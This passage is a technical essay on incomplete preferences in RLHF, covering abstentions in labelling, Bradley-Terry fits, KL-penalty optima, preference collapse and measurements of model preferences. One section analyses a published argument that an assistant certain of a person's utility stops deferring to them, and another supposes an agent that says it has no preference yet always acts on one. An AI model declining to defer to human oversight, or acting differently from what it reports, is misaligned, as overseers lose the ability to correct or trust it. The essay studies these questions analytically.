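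One experiment displayed either the points or the regret beside each route, with about 40 people in each group. Another trained people to calculate one of the two, with ten people in each group. Both methods moved people's labels significantly towards the standard the experimenters had picked. A third experiment, with nine people in each group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards points, while a question about better decision-making produced no significant shift. Steered labels usually yielded better reward functions, though not when people had trained to count points and then labelled routes in the same game.

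Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a way to improve preference data. In their game it can be, because everyone has learned the true value of a coin. Nobody can teach labellers the true value of a clumsy phrase in a condolence letter. A developer could still train them to apply a rule that ranks every pair of letters, and their labels would then fit a Bradley-Terry model better, whether or not they had gaps to begin with. (The experimenters themselves left out every "can't tell".)

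### Three ways to treat an abstention

Suppose the form includes "I can't rank these", and labellers choose it whenever they compare A with B or A+ with B. The developer can drop those comparisons, count them as ties with half a win for each letter, or keep the abstention as a separate label.

Adding a stock letter copied from a website shows what happens to dropped pairs. Labellers choose A over the stock letter 80 per cent of the time, B over the stock letter 90 per cent of the time and, as before, A+ over A 90 per cent of the time. If the stock letter has a Zermelo strength of 1, A has strength 4, B has 9, and A+ has 36, nine times A's. The model therefore predicts that B will beat A with probability 9/13, or 69 per cent, and that A+ will beat B with probability 36/45, or 80 per cent.

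The model calculates these predictions, about pairs that every labeller declined to rank, from comparisons with the stock letter. If labellers had chosen B over the stock letter only 70 per cent of the time, B's strength would have been 2.3 and the model would have ranked it below A. Two letters can both be better than a bad one even when there is no ranking between them, but a Bradley-Terry model ranks them by how often labellers prefer each to the bad one.

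If the developer enters each abstention as half a win for each letter, its loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest at $d = 0$, so each abstention pulls the two scores together, exactly as a tie would. As in the earlier fit, this weakens the clear preference for A+ over A. The table assumes equal numbers of comparisons for the five pairs involved.

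| Treatment of abstentions | A+ over A | A+ over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What labellers answer* | *90%* | *abstain* | *abstain* |
| Drop them | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Enter them as one half | 76% | 64% | 65% |

Dropping the abstentions preserves the preference that people did express, but unrelated comparisons then determine B's position. Entering them as halves keeps B closer to both letters, but it also trains the model to treat A and B as nearly equal, which no labeller said they were. Christiano and colleagues note that genuine ties are informative as long as they are not too common, but an abstention entered as a tie supplies false information of the same kind.

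A Bradley-Terry model assigns probabilities to only two outcomes, so a developer who labels abstentions but trains only on the choices gets the same scores as one who discards them. Training on the abstentions requires a model that allows a third outcome. Even without such a model, the developer can use the labels to find pairs on which people abstained but the Bradley-Terry model predicts a strong preference. The labels also make the small-improvement test possible.

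### What an even split can mean

If labellers can't abstain, their choices hide their preference gaps. An even split between A and B might come from labellers who are indifferent and pick at random, from labellers who have a preference gap and pick at random, or from two camps, one that strictly prefers warm letters and one that strictly prefers restrained ones. If each labeller judges the pair once, the dataset and the fitted scores look the same in all three cases. Two more questions would help separate these cases.

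| Labellers | A or B? | A or B, a week later? | A+ or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Even split | Many switch | Nearly all choose A+ |
| With a preference gap | Even split | Many switch | Even split |
| In two camps | Even split | Few switch | Even split |

The last entry depends on the assumption that people who like restrained letters don't care enough about one clumsy phrase to change sides. The even splits in the letters example therefore rule out general indifference, but they could come from two groups of people with complete preferences. Repeating the question can also mislead, because a labeller with a preference gap who always picks the shorter letter will give the same answer every time and look like someone who prefers restrained letters.

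Few datasets repeat questions, but in those that do, many answers change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 68 per cent of them. "Slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the developers used only "much better" answers to test their models. The sample is small, and people can also change their answers because they are careless.

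In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply decades of survey research to this problem. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and the distribution of answers can shift dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know". In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts in one analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that don't reflect a preference, and being cautious with preferences that people construct on the spot.

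This scheme does not handle preference gaps well. The reader of the letters has firm opinions about warmth, restraint and clumsy phrases, and lacks only an overall ranking. If asked repeatedly to choose between A and B, the reader may answer inconsistently, and a developer who discards inconsistent labellers may lose the reader's sound judgment that A+ is better than A. Judging consistency pair by pair would be safer.

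In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguished two possible causes of an even split. Users may disagree, for instance about the best season, or the two responses may be paraphrases of each other. Three annotators estimated how ten people would split between the responses in each of 150 pairs. An existing reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then trained a model to give the chosen response a larger lead when simulated labellers agreed about it, which raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63. The size of the required lead depends only on how evenly the simulated labellers split, so the method treats disagreement, paraphrase and preference gaps alike.

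### How a forced choice looks to an assistant

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue that forced choices can make a rational person look unreliable, and that an AI assistant may then stop deferring to them. They use a game in which the assistant has a proposal $x$ and a status quo $o$. The assistant can carry out $x$, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows $x$ or switches the assistant off. It aims to maximise the person's utility $\nu$, which it must learn from their choices.

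Suppose the assistant has a single estimate of $\nu$ and treats it as certain. Suppose also that the person makes mistakes and would let $x$ go ahead with probability $p$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The assistant then values deferring at

$$p\,\nu(x) + (1-p)\,\nu(o).$$

This is less than the larger of the two utilities unless they are equal, so the assistant does better by deciding for itself. In 1,000 simulated games, an assistant that learned a single best estimate from 30 noisy choices never deferred.

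Now give the person two utilities, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, say for warmth and restraint, and no preference where the two conflict. Write $\Delta_1 = \nu_1(x) - \nu_1(y)$ and $\Delta_2 = \nu_2(x) - \nu_2(y)$. A person who has to choose between $x$ and $y$ strikes a balance, choosing $x$ if $w\Delta_1 + (1-w)\Delta_2$ is positive. The weight $w$ is slightly different each time, because the person draws it afresh for every choice from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 when $s$ is large. Its mean is $t$, and a larger value of the parameter $s$ makes it narrower. When $s$ is large, the weighted sum is roughly normal, with mean $t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2$ and standard deviation $\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|$, where $\tau^2 = t(1-t)/s$. This gives their Lemma 4:

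$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. To the assistant, the person looks like someone with the single utility $t\nu_1 + (1-t)\nu_2$ who makes mistakes, especially when warmth and restraint pull in opposite directions.

For example, let A beat B by 1 on warmth and lose by 1 on restraint, with $t = 1/2$ and $s = 25$, so that $\tau = 0.1$. The person chooses A over B half the time. Suppose repairing A's clumsy phrase to make A+ adds 0.05 to both utilities. The person then chooses A+ over B 60 per cent of the time, and A+ over A every time, since no weighting could favour A. In the assistant's data, the person appears barely able to tell A+ from B, although they have made no mistakes.

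By the earlier argument, an assistant with no uncertainty will never defer to such a person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preference data is "flawed from the start". They propose letting people report that options are incomparable and having the assistant learn several utilities. If the person is rational, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is at least as good on every utility and better on one. The assistant still might not defer, because carrying out $x$ may be undominated too.

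The argument holds only if the weight $w$ changes from one choice to the next. If $w$ stayed fixed, the person's choices would fit one utility function perfectly, and the person would look fully rational despite the gaps in their preferences. The argument also assumes that the assistant is certain of the person's utility, because an unsure assistant may still defer, even to someone who seems to make mistakes. An ordinary reward model outputs a single score with no measure of uncertainty, but standard RLHF does not put the policy in this game.

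A large $s$ is also in some tension with a preference gap. If $s$ is 2,500 in the example, the person chooses A+ over B 99 per cent of the time, so the small improvement decides the choice almost as reliably as it would for someone indifferent between A and B. The approximation is therefore most accurate for people who behave almost as if their preferences were complete.

### Whether forcing a ranking distorts values

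Ruth Chang's objection would apply even if forced choices were consistent. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, the philosopher argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that AI systems become misaligned when they act on such rankings at scale. The interviewer objected that these systems would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied by comparing the systems to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. Even if the career is a good one, the child loses the chance to commit to an option, and Chang thinks such a commitment creates a new reason in that option's favour. On this view, a machine can't make the commitment for someone, so it should recognise hard choices and leave them to the person.

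For the condolence letters, the system could easily do this by showing the user both A and B. But it would first have to identify the choice as hard, and Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents designed to optimise several objectives cannot identify incommensurable options. Abstentions are among the few labels that could teach a system which choices are hard, and dropping them or counting them as half a win for each response discards that information.

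Chang had made the broader claim in the New Statesman (2021) that AI assumes one of two options must be better or both must be equally good. The education writer Stephen Downes disputes this, pointing out that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities. That is true of a network's internal processing, but Chang's claim still applies to a reward model, which has to express the result as one score.

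A better reply is that forced choices still carry information. Under the model behind Lemma 4, how often a person picks each option reveals their averaged utility, which is useful to a system that must send one letter and cannot ask. Inconsistent choices are informative too, because the person is most inconsistent where their utilities conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. But the developer needs repeated judgments of the same pair to measure these frequencies, and a typical preference dataset has only one judgment per pair. The system also cannot work out from an averaged utility which choices to hand back to the user.

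Some apparent gaps in preferences may also be due to ignorance. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has a single utility but cannot detect differences smaller than some threshold. If A has utility 0, B has 0.75 and A+ has 1.5, and the threshold is 1, this person prefers A+ to A and cannot rank B against either. These answers match the reader's, but this person has a true order, with B in the middle, where the Bradley-Terry fit put it. Forcing this person to choose adds errors to the data but does not distort their underlying preferences.

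Chang sets aside cases of incomplete information, but a labeller who clicks "can't tell" may not know whether theirs is one. It would help to revise A+ into a letter that the labeller clearly prefers to A+. With a fixed threshold of 1, the new letter must have a utility above 2.5, so the labeller should also prefer it to B. If the labeller still can't rank the new letter against B, a fixed threshold does not explain the abstentions, though it may be harder to compare a warm letter with a restrained one than to compare two drafts of the same letter.

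## Whether a ranking of outputs completes the policy's preferences

People use the policy and not the reward model, so the reward model's ranking matters only if training passes it on. One argument that it does has four steps:

1. The reward model ranks every pair of outputs.
2. Optimisation moves the policy towards outputs with higher scores.
3. The policy therefore comes to choose as if it ranked every pair of outputs.
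4. It therefore ranks every pair of outcomes, meaning the states of the world that its outputs describe or bring about.

Goodman (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces a problem to a single number, and single numbers cannot represent options as on a par. Goodman infers that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try.

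The claim about the reward model holds for the condolence letters, whose fitted scores were +0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

### Training for the score alone

Suppose the developer trains for a high average score and charges no penalty. For a given prompt the average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y),$$

which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A+ raises it by 0.0058, however the policy spreads the rest, so it always pays to move the next point as well. The best policy writes A+ every time. More generally, an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some policy that always gives the same output is optimal. A policy that randomises can at best equal it, by dividing its probability among outputs that tie for the top score. (Objectives that are not linear in these probabilities,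 such as those of Nash-style learning, can make randomising strictly better.)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with two answers that split labellers 51 to 49. Even a perfectly accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher score, and the policy that maximizes this score never gives the second. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this result "distribution collapse" and treats it as a flaw in the objective itself.

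The policy that always writes A+ is optimal whether B scores above or below A. Training without a penalty, carried to its limit, therefore produces a policy that reflects which letter ranks first but not how the other two compare.

Nor does a policy that always writes the same letter show that the letter scored higher than its rivals. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied gradient ascent, the series of small adjustments by which training raises the average reward. For a policy that picks directly among a few outcomes, the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

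$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the amount by which the reward of $i$ exceeds the policy's current average. Take a reward that gives A+ and B 1 each and A 0, and a policy that starts by writing them 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so A+ and B both have an advantage of 0.3. The rate is then $0.4 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, and A+ pulls ahead of B although the two tie. The drift slows as A disappears, because the advantages shrink towards zero, and it would never start if there were no worse letter to move away from. But it goes on in the same direction, and a policy trained like this can end up writing A+ almost exclusively without any score having favoured A+ over B.

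### What the KL penalty changes

With the KL penalty, the developer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

over probabilities that sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy, from which DPO starts. Add a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ to enforce the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

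$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every output, $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, because substituting it back turns the objective into a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest only when $\pi = \pi^*$. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every output that the reference policy could produce, so it never collapses completely. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it by the mid-2000s,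 and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

If the reference policy writes the three letters equally often, the fitted scores give these probabilities:

| Penalty | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 53% | 30% | 17% |
| β = 0.5 | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty preserves some randomness, but it also carries the whole ranking into the policy. For any two outputs, the optimum satisfies

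$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} + \frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta},$$

which is the relationship behind DPO's implicit reward. The trained policy therefore reflects even the difference between B and A, which has no effect on the optimum without the penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to show how sensitive the optimum is. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's odds by more than $10^{43}$. If two outputs have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy at any $\beta$. If one output has the higher reward and the other is more probable under the reference policy, one value of $\beta$ makes them equally probable. For a reference policy that writes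 B ten times as often as A+, that value is $0.576/\log 10$, or about 0.25. The trained policy writes B more often than A+ if $\beta$ is larger than this, and less often if it is smaller.

So optimisation does move the policy towards higher scores, in the sense that an output's odds against another rise with its lead in score. How far they move depends on $\beta$, and the values developers use tend to be small. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. (Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, and values of $\beta$ from systems with differently scaled rewards are hard to compare.)

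Optimisation can turn a preference gap into a strong preference. None of the labellers preferred A+ to B, and their choices split evenly between the two. The Bradley-Terry fit still gave A+ a 64 per cent chance against B, and at $\beta = 0.1$ optimisation turns that into odds of more than 300 to 1 in favour of A+.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues called it preference collapse when a trained policy virtually ignores what a minority of labellers prefer. They traced it to the reference policy and showed that it can happen even if the reward model represents the labellers' preferences perfectly. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds between two outputs are the reference odds multiplied by the labellers' odds. Suppose 80 per cent of labellers prefer the first of two answers, but the reference policy writes the second 99 times as often. The trained policy then writes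 the first only 4 per cent of the time that it writes either, so in this case it virtually ignores the majority's preference instead of the minority's.

Such lopsided reference odds seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the models usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were more moderate. Length may be the reason. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of each successive word or piece of a word, so a longer answer tends to be far less probable than a shorter one.

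Slocum and colleagues emphasise the other source of collapse, a small $\beta$. With a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the labellers' odds to the tenth power, so an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999 per cent. They argue that if someone has no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained policy would still use one of them nearly always. That depends on how close the split is to even. An exactly even split would stay even, while a 55 to 45 split would become 88 to 12 at $\beta = 0.1$ and half a billion to one at $\beta = 0.01$.

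Raising $\beta$ isn't a free remedy. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, a heavier penalty also keeps the policy close to a model that fits human preferences less well. Xiao and colleagues instead looked for a different penalty, one whose optimum would match the reward model's own choice probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

Let the developer add some function $R(\pi(y))$ to each output's reward. At the optimum,

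$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0.$$

A matching policy also has $r(y) = \log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. Putting the two together gives $R + \pi R' = -\log \pi$ plus a constant, and the solution is

$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so the developer can ignore them and maximise the average of $r(y) - \log\pi(y)$. The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Maximising this objective is equivalent to maximising the average reward with a KL penalty, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, so the resulting policy would write the letters 53, 30 and 17 per cent of the time.

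Nearly all the texts a language model can produce are gibberish, and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over those too. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with this bonus, its perplexity, which is low for natural text, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Their working version applies the entropy term only to outputs that are reasonably probable under the reference policy and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's predictions from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B's answers also became more than twice as long.

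Later researchers made the trade-off adjustable. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ and a separate cost, with weight $\beta$, for text that the reference policy finds improbable. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right),$$

and $\alpha = 1$ gives each side of a disagreement its proportional share, apart from the influence of the reference policy. Their models did best somewhere between that and the ordinary penalty. One reason may be that much disagreement between labellers is random error, which a policy that leans towards the majority filters out.

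GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards instead, so that all outputs above a quality threshold end up equally probable. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proved that exact matching is impossible for a broad class of methods that treat training as a game.

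These remedies restore variety without restoring a preference gap. Preference matching reproduces the reward model's prediction that A+ beats B 64 per cent of the time, although labellers split evenly between the two. A threshold just below B's score would make A+ and B equally probable, but it would separate B from A, and labellers split evenly on that pair too.

### Whether leftover randomness is a preference gap

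At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy still writes B 30 per cent of the time. The small-improvement test, applied to the probabilities, can show whether this randomness could be a preference gap. If two letters have the same score and the reference policy is uniform, the trained policy is equally likely to write either. If an edit then raises one letter's score by 0.1, its share of their combined probability rises from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 73 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.995 per cent at $\beta = 0.01$. Every improvement reflected in the reward model's score changes the odds, whereas with a preference gap some improvements would leave them unchanged. The policy therefore has a soft ranking, which is complete but noisy.

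Unfortunately, this version of the test could never have found a gap. Given that a policy writes either $y$ or $y'$, the chance that it writes $y$ is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y)+\pi(y')},$$

which is Zermelo's formula with the policy's own probabilities as the strengths. If A and B are equally probable and A+ is nine times as probable as A, then A+ is nine times as probable as B, by arithmetic alone. The same goes for the reference policy, before any preference training. It would also give a loaded die complete preferences over its faces. How often a system writes something is poor evidence about what it prefers.

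It is better to show the system two letters and ask it to choose. Each pair is then a separate prompt, with "the first letter" and "the second letter" as the possible outputs. A reward model scores outputs prompt by prompt, and its scores for one prompt don't constrain its scores for another. It could score "A+" 2.2 higher than "A" when the choice is between those two, and score the two answers equally when the choice involves B. At $\beta = 1$, with a uniform reference policy, the trained system would choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time and split evenly on the other two pairs. This matches the labellers' choices, which no scores for the letters themselves could reproduce. The reward model's ranking is complete for every prompt, yet the policy's choices have the pattern of a preference gap.

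That pattern would be fragile in practice. A learned reward model rarely produces exact ties, and at $\beta = 0.01$ a lead of 0.05 becomes odds of about 150 to 1. The even splits would become near-certain choices whose direction could be accidental. The policy might choose A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+. Each pair would have a clear winner, but the choices would form a cycle, so they wouldn't amount to a ranking. A complete ranking within each prompt doesn't rule this out, so the claim that the policy comes to choose as if it ranked every pair also requires some assurance that the scores are consistent across prompts.

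Even if the splits persist, their cause may be unclear. Wang rejects the idea that high entropy in a policy's choices indicates a hard choice, since equally good options and uncertainty also spread the probabilities evenly. The small-improvement test rules out indifference but not uncertainty, because a system that was unsure how much the colleague values restraint could also split evenly on both pairs that involve B.

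### Outputs and outcomes

A ranking of a policy's outputs doesn't establish that the policy has complete preferences over outcomes, because the output "I have no preference between these" can have the highest score.

Suppose a user describes two letters and asks the system which it would rather the colleague received. The reward model might score three possible answers like this:

| Letters on offer | "The first" | "The second" | "I have no preference" |
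|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A+ and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These scores rank every answer to every question. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained system almost always names A+ in the first case and reports no preference in the other two. Together, these three answers describe a preference gap. Similarly, an examiner can rank every essay on whether law or music is the better career and give the top mark to one that concludes neither is better.

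This also answers much of Goodman's argument. Goodman equates the objective function with a person's utility function when the algorithm is meant to evaluate options and recommend the best. An objective that assigns a number to each career does rank the careers. But training a language model assigns numbers to what the model writes about the careers, and a single scale of better and worse answers can include the answer that two careers are on a par.

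Sometimes an output is nearly the same thing as an outcome, and ranking outputs then comes close to ranking outcomes. This happens when a user asks the policy for a letter and sends a colleague whatever it writes. For most of the outcomes that matter in the shutdown problem, such as running for one day or for ten, scoring a text that mentions the outcomes is much further from ranking them.

Wang doubts the worth of such answers for two reasons. First, a language model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona predicts what a decision-maker would say and has no stake in either city, so it can call a choice hard without facing one. Second, a model could in principle learn which choices people find hard, but labellers would need training to tell incomparable options from equal ones. If labellers prefer decisive answers, the scores in the table would be reversed, and training would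 teach the system to state preferences whether or not it had any. The objection shows that a complete ranking of outputs is compatible with a system that expresses gaps in its preferences, but not that ordinary training produces such a system.

### What the policy takes from its reward

The argument so far assumes that the policy is the exact optimum. Xiao and colleagues state that this requires a policy that can take on any probabilities and training that finds the best ones. Real training fully meets neither condition, and it covers few situations. The formula for the optimum applies to one prompt at a time. A reward model can score any text, but training uses only the scores of outputs that the policy writes in response to the training prompts. If the policy never writes B, the position of B in the ranking has no direct effect on the policy. The policy's behaviour elsewhere depends on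 how the network generalises, which the optimum for the training prompts does not determine.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward is not the optimization target. On his view, reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to a well-scored output, and the trained system need not contain the reward function or aim at high reward. Training on condolence letters might strengthen the habits of checking for clumsy phrases and mentioning the dead person by name. Neither habit involves a view on how one letter compares with another. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the process that adjusts an agent during training from the process that selects its actions, which is the only one of the two that continues after training.

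The claim is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether the deployed system still uses the reward model's scores matters here. If a developer samples twenty letters for each request and sends the one that the reward model scores highest, the reward model is part of the system, and its ranking decides between any two letters in the sample. Turner's argument is stronger for an ordinary policy, which runs without the reward model after training.

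The points above remove a reason for thinking that trained policies must have complete preferences, but they are not evidence that those preferences have gaps. A policy could still have acquired complete preferences from its pretraining text, or its preferences could be too unstable for the question of completeness to have a clear answer.

### Agents that have to choose

A defender of the four-step argument can reply that developers increasingly train systems to act, and an agent that acts has to choose. An assistant with access to the user's email must send the colleague letter A, letter B, or nothing. Its developer can score both its actions and its statements, and these may not match. Because labellers like modest answers, the assistant might learn to say that it has no preference, but also learn to send B every time.

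The assistant doesn't always have to choose between the letters, since it could ask the user, and training could score that action highest. But an AI system can't always stop to ask. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which might meet many hard choices on one journey and would be dangerous if it handed each one to the driver. Trading, healthcare and military systems can face similar time limits.

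A person with a gap in their preferences can still pick an option, so making a choice doesn't show that they have a preference. The difference shows when someone improves one of the options, and here the reply is strong. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on which letter the colleague receives, not on the alternatives. Then each letter has a single score across all the agent's choices, as in the Bradley-Terry fit. With a uniform reference policy, an optimally trained agent that nearly always sends A+ rather than A therefore can't be close to evenly split both between A and a third letter and between A+ and that third letter. An agent that training has brought near this optimum will act as though its preferences over the letters were complete, at least in situations like those it trained on, whatever it says when asked.

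The crucial assumption is that an action's reward does not depend on the available alternatives. A developer could instead give the agent 0 for sending a letter when a plainly better draft of the same letter was available, and 1 for sending anything else. Sending A would then earn 0 if A+ was available and 1 if the only alternative was B, so every action would still get a number. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy sends A+ rather than A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. It splits evenly between A and B, and still splits evenly between A+ and B after someone repairs the clumsy phrase in A. The ties are exact only because a fixed rule sets the rewards. A reward model that learned the rule from comparisons would probably get the rewards slightly wrong, and a small $\beta$ would magnify the error.

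## How complete language models' preferences are when measured

Experiments that measure language models' preferences mostly use questions about outcomes, so they bear on the last step of the argument that training completes those preferences. In the best-known experiment, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and calculated the probability of choosing each outcome from the answers.

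Decisiveness, the average confidence with which a model picks one outcome over the other, served as a proxy for completeness. A model that picks the same outcome in 95 per cent of trials is more decisive about that pair than one that picks it in 55 per cent. Decisiveness rose with scale, as measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models the chance of finding one among three outcomes was less than 1 per cent.

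They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal curve, $d$ is the mean for $x$ minus the mean for $y$, and $s^2$ is the sum of their variances.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models' preferences become more complete and more transitive as the models get larger.

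### What forced choices leave open

Decisiveness can understate or overstate completeness. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but the lowest possible decisiveness. A model with the condolence reader's preferences would have gaps, but it would look fully decisive if it settled every hard case by picking the shorter letter. Mazeika and colleagues mention "preferential gaps" in their background section, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report one.

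A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either. The Thurstonian model ranks all outcomes by their means, but because each outcome has its own variance, it can imitate a gap quite well. Give letters A+ and A means of 0.64 and −0.64 and standard deviations of 0.71, and give B a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The model then predicts that people will choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time, and that A+ against B and B against A will each split about 52 to 48. That is very close to the labellers' actual choices, yet the means still put B between A+ and A. (With more letters, comparisons in which B clearly beat something bad would make such a large variance harder to sustain.)

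One example from Mazeika and colleagues is close to a small-improvement test. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" expresses indifference, and they show that treating such answers as an even split improves the fit. But a gap in the model's preferences would also show up as an even split. And raising $3,000 to $10,000 is not a small improvement, so a person with a gap between $3,000 and the car might well take the $10,000. A more informative test would check whether GPT-4o still answers "A" in both orders when the choice is between $3,100 and the car, while preferring $3,100 to $3,000.

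The trend with scale is also weak evidence about the effect of preference training. The models tested are chat models, so all the measurements were made after post-training, with no comparison to the same networks before it. Larger models might be more decisive because of what they learned in pretraining, because preference training affects them more, or because they follow the question better.

### When models may decline to choose

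In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of the two options. When the models compared abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. So at least some of the decisiveness in forced-choice studies comes from requiring a choice. Neither answer shows that a model's preferences are incomplete, though. "Equal Preference" describes indifference, which complete preferences allow, and "Depends" is a sensible reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy in general, even from someone who could rank them in every actual case.

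Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers when they ranked each model's values. For Llama-3.1-405B, this raised the correlation between its stated ranking and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to support a ranking.

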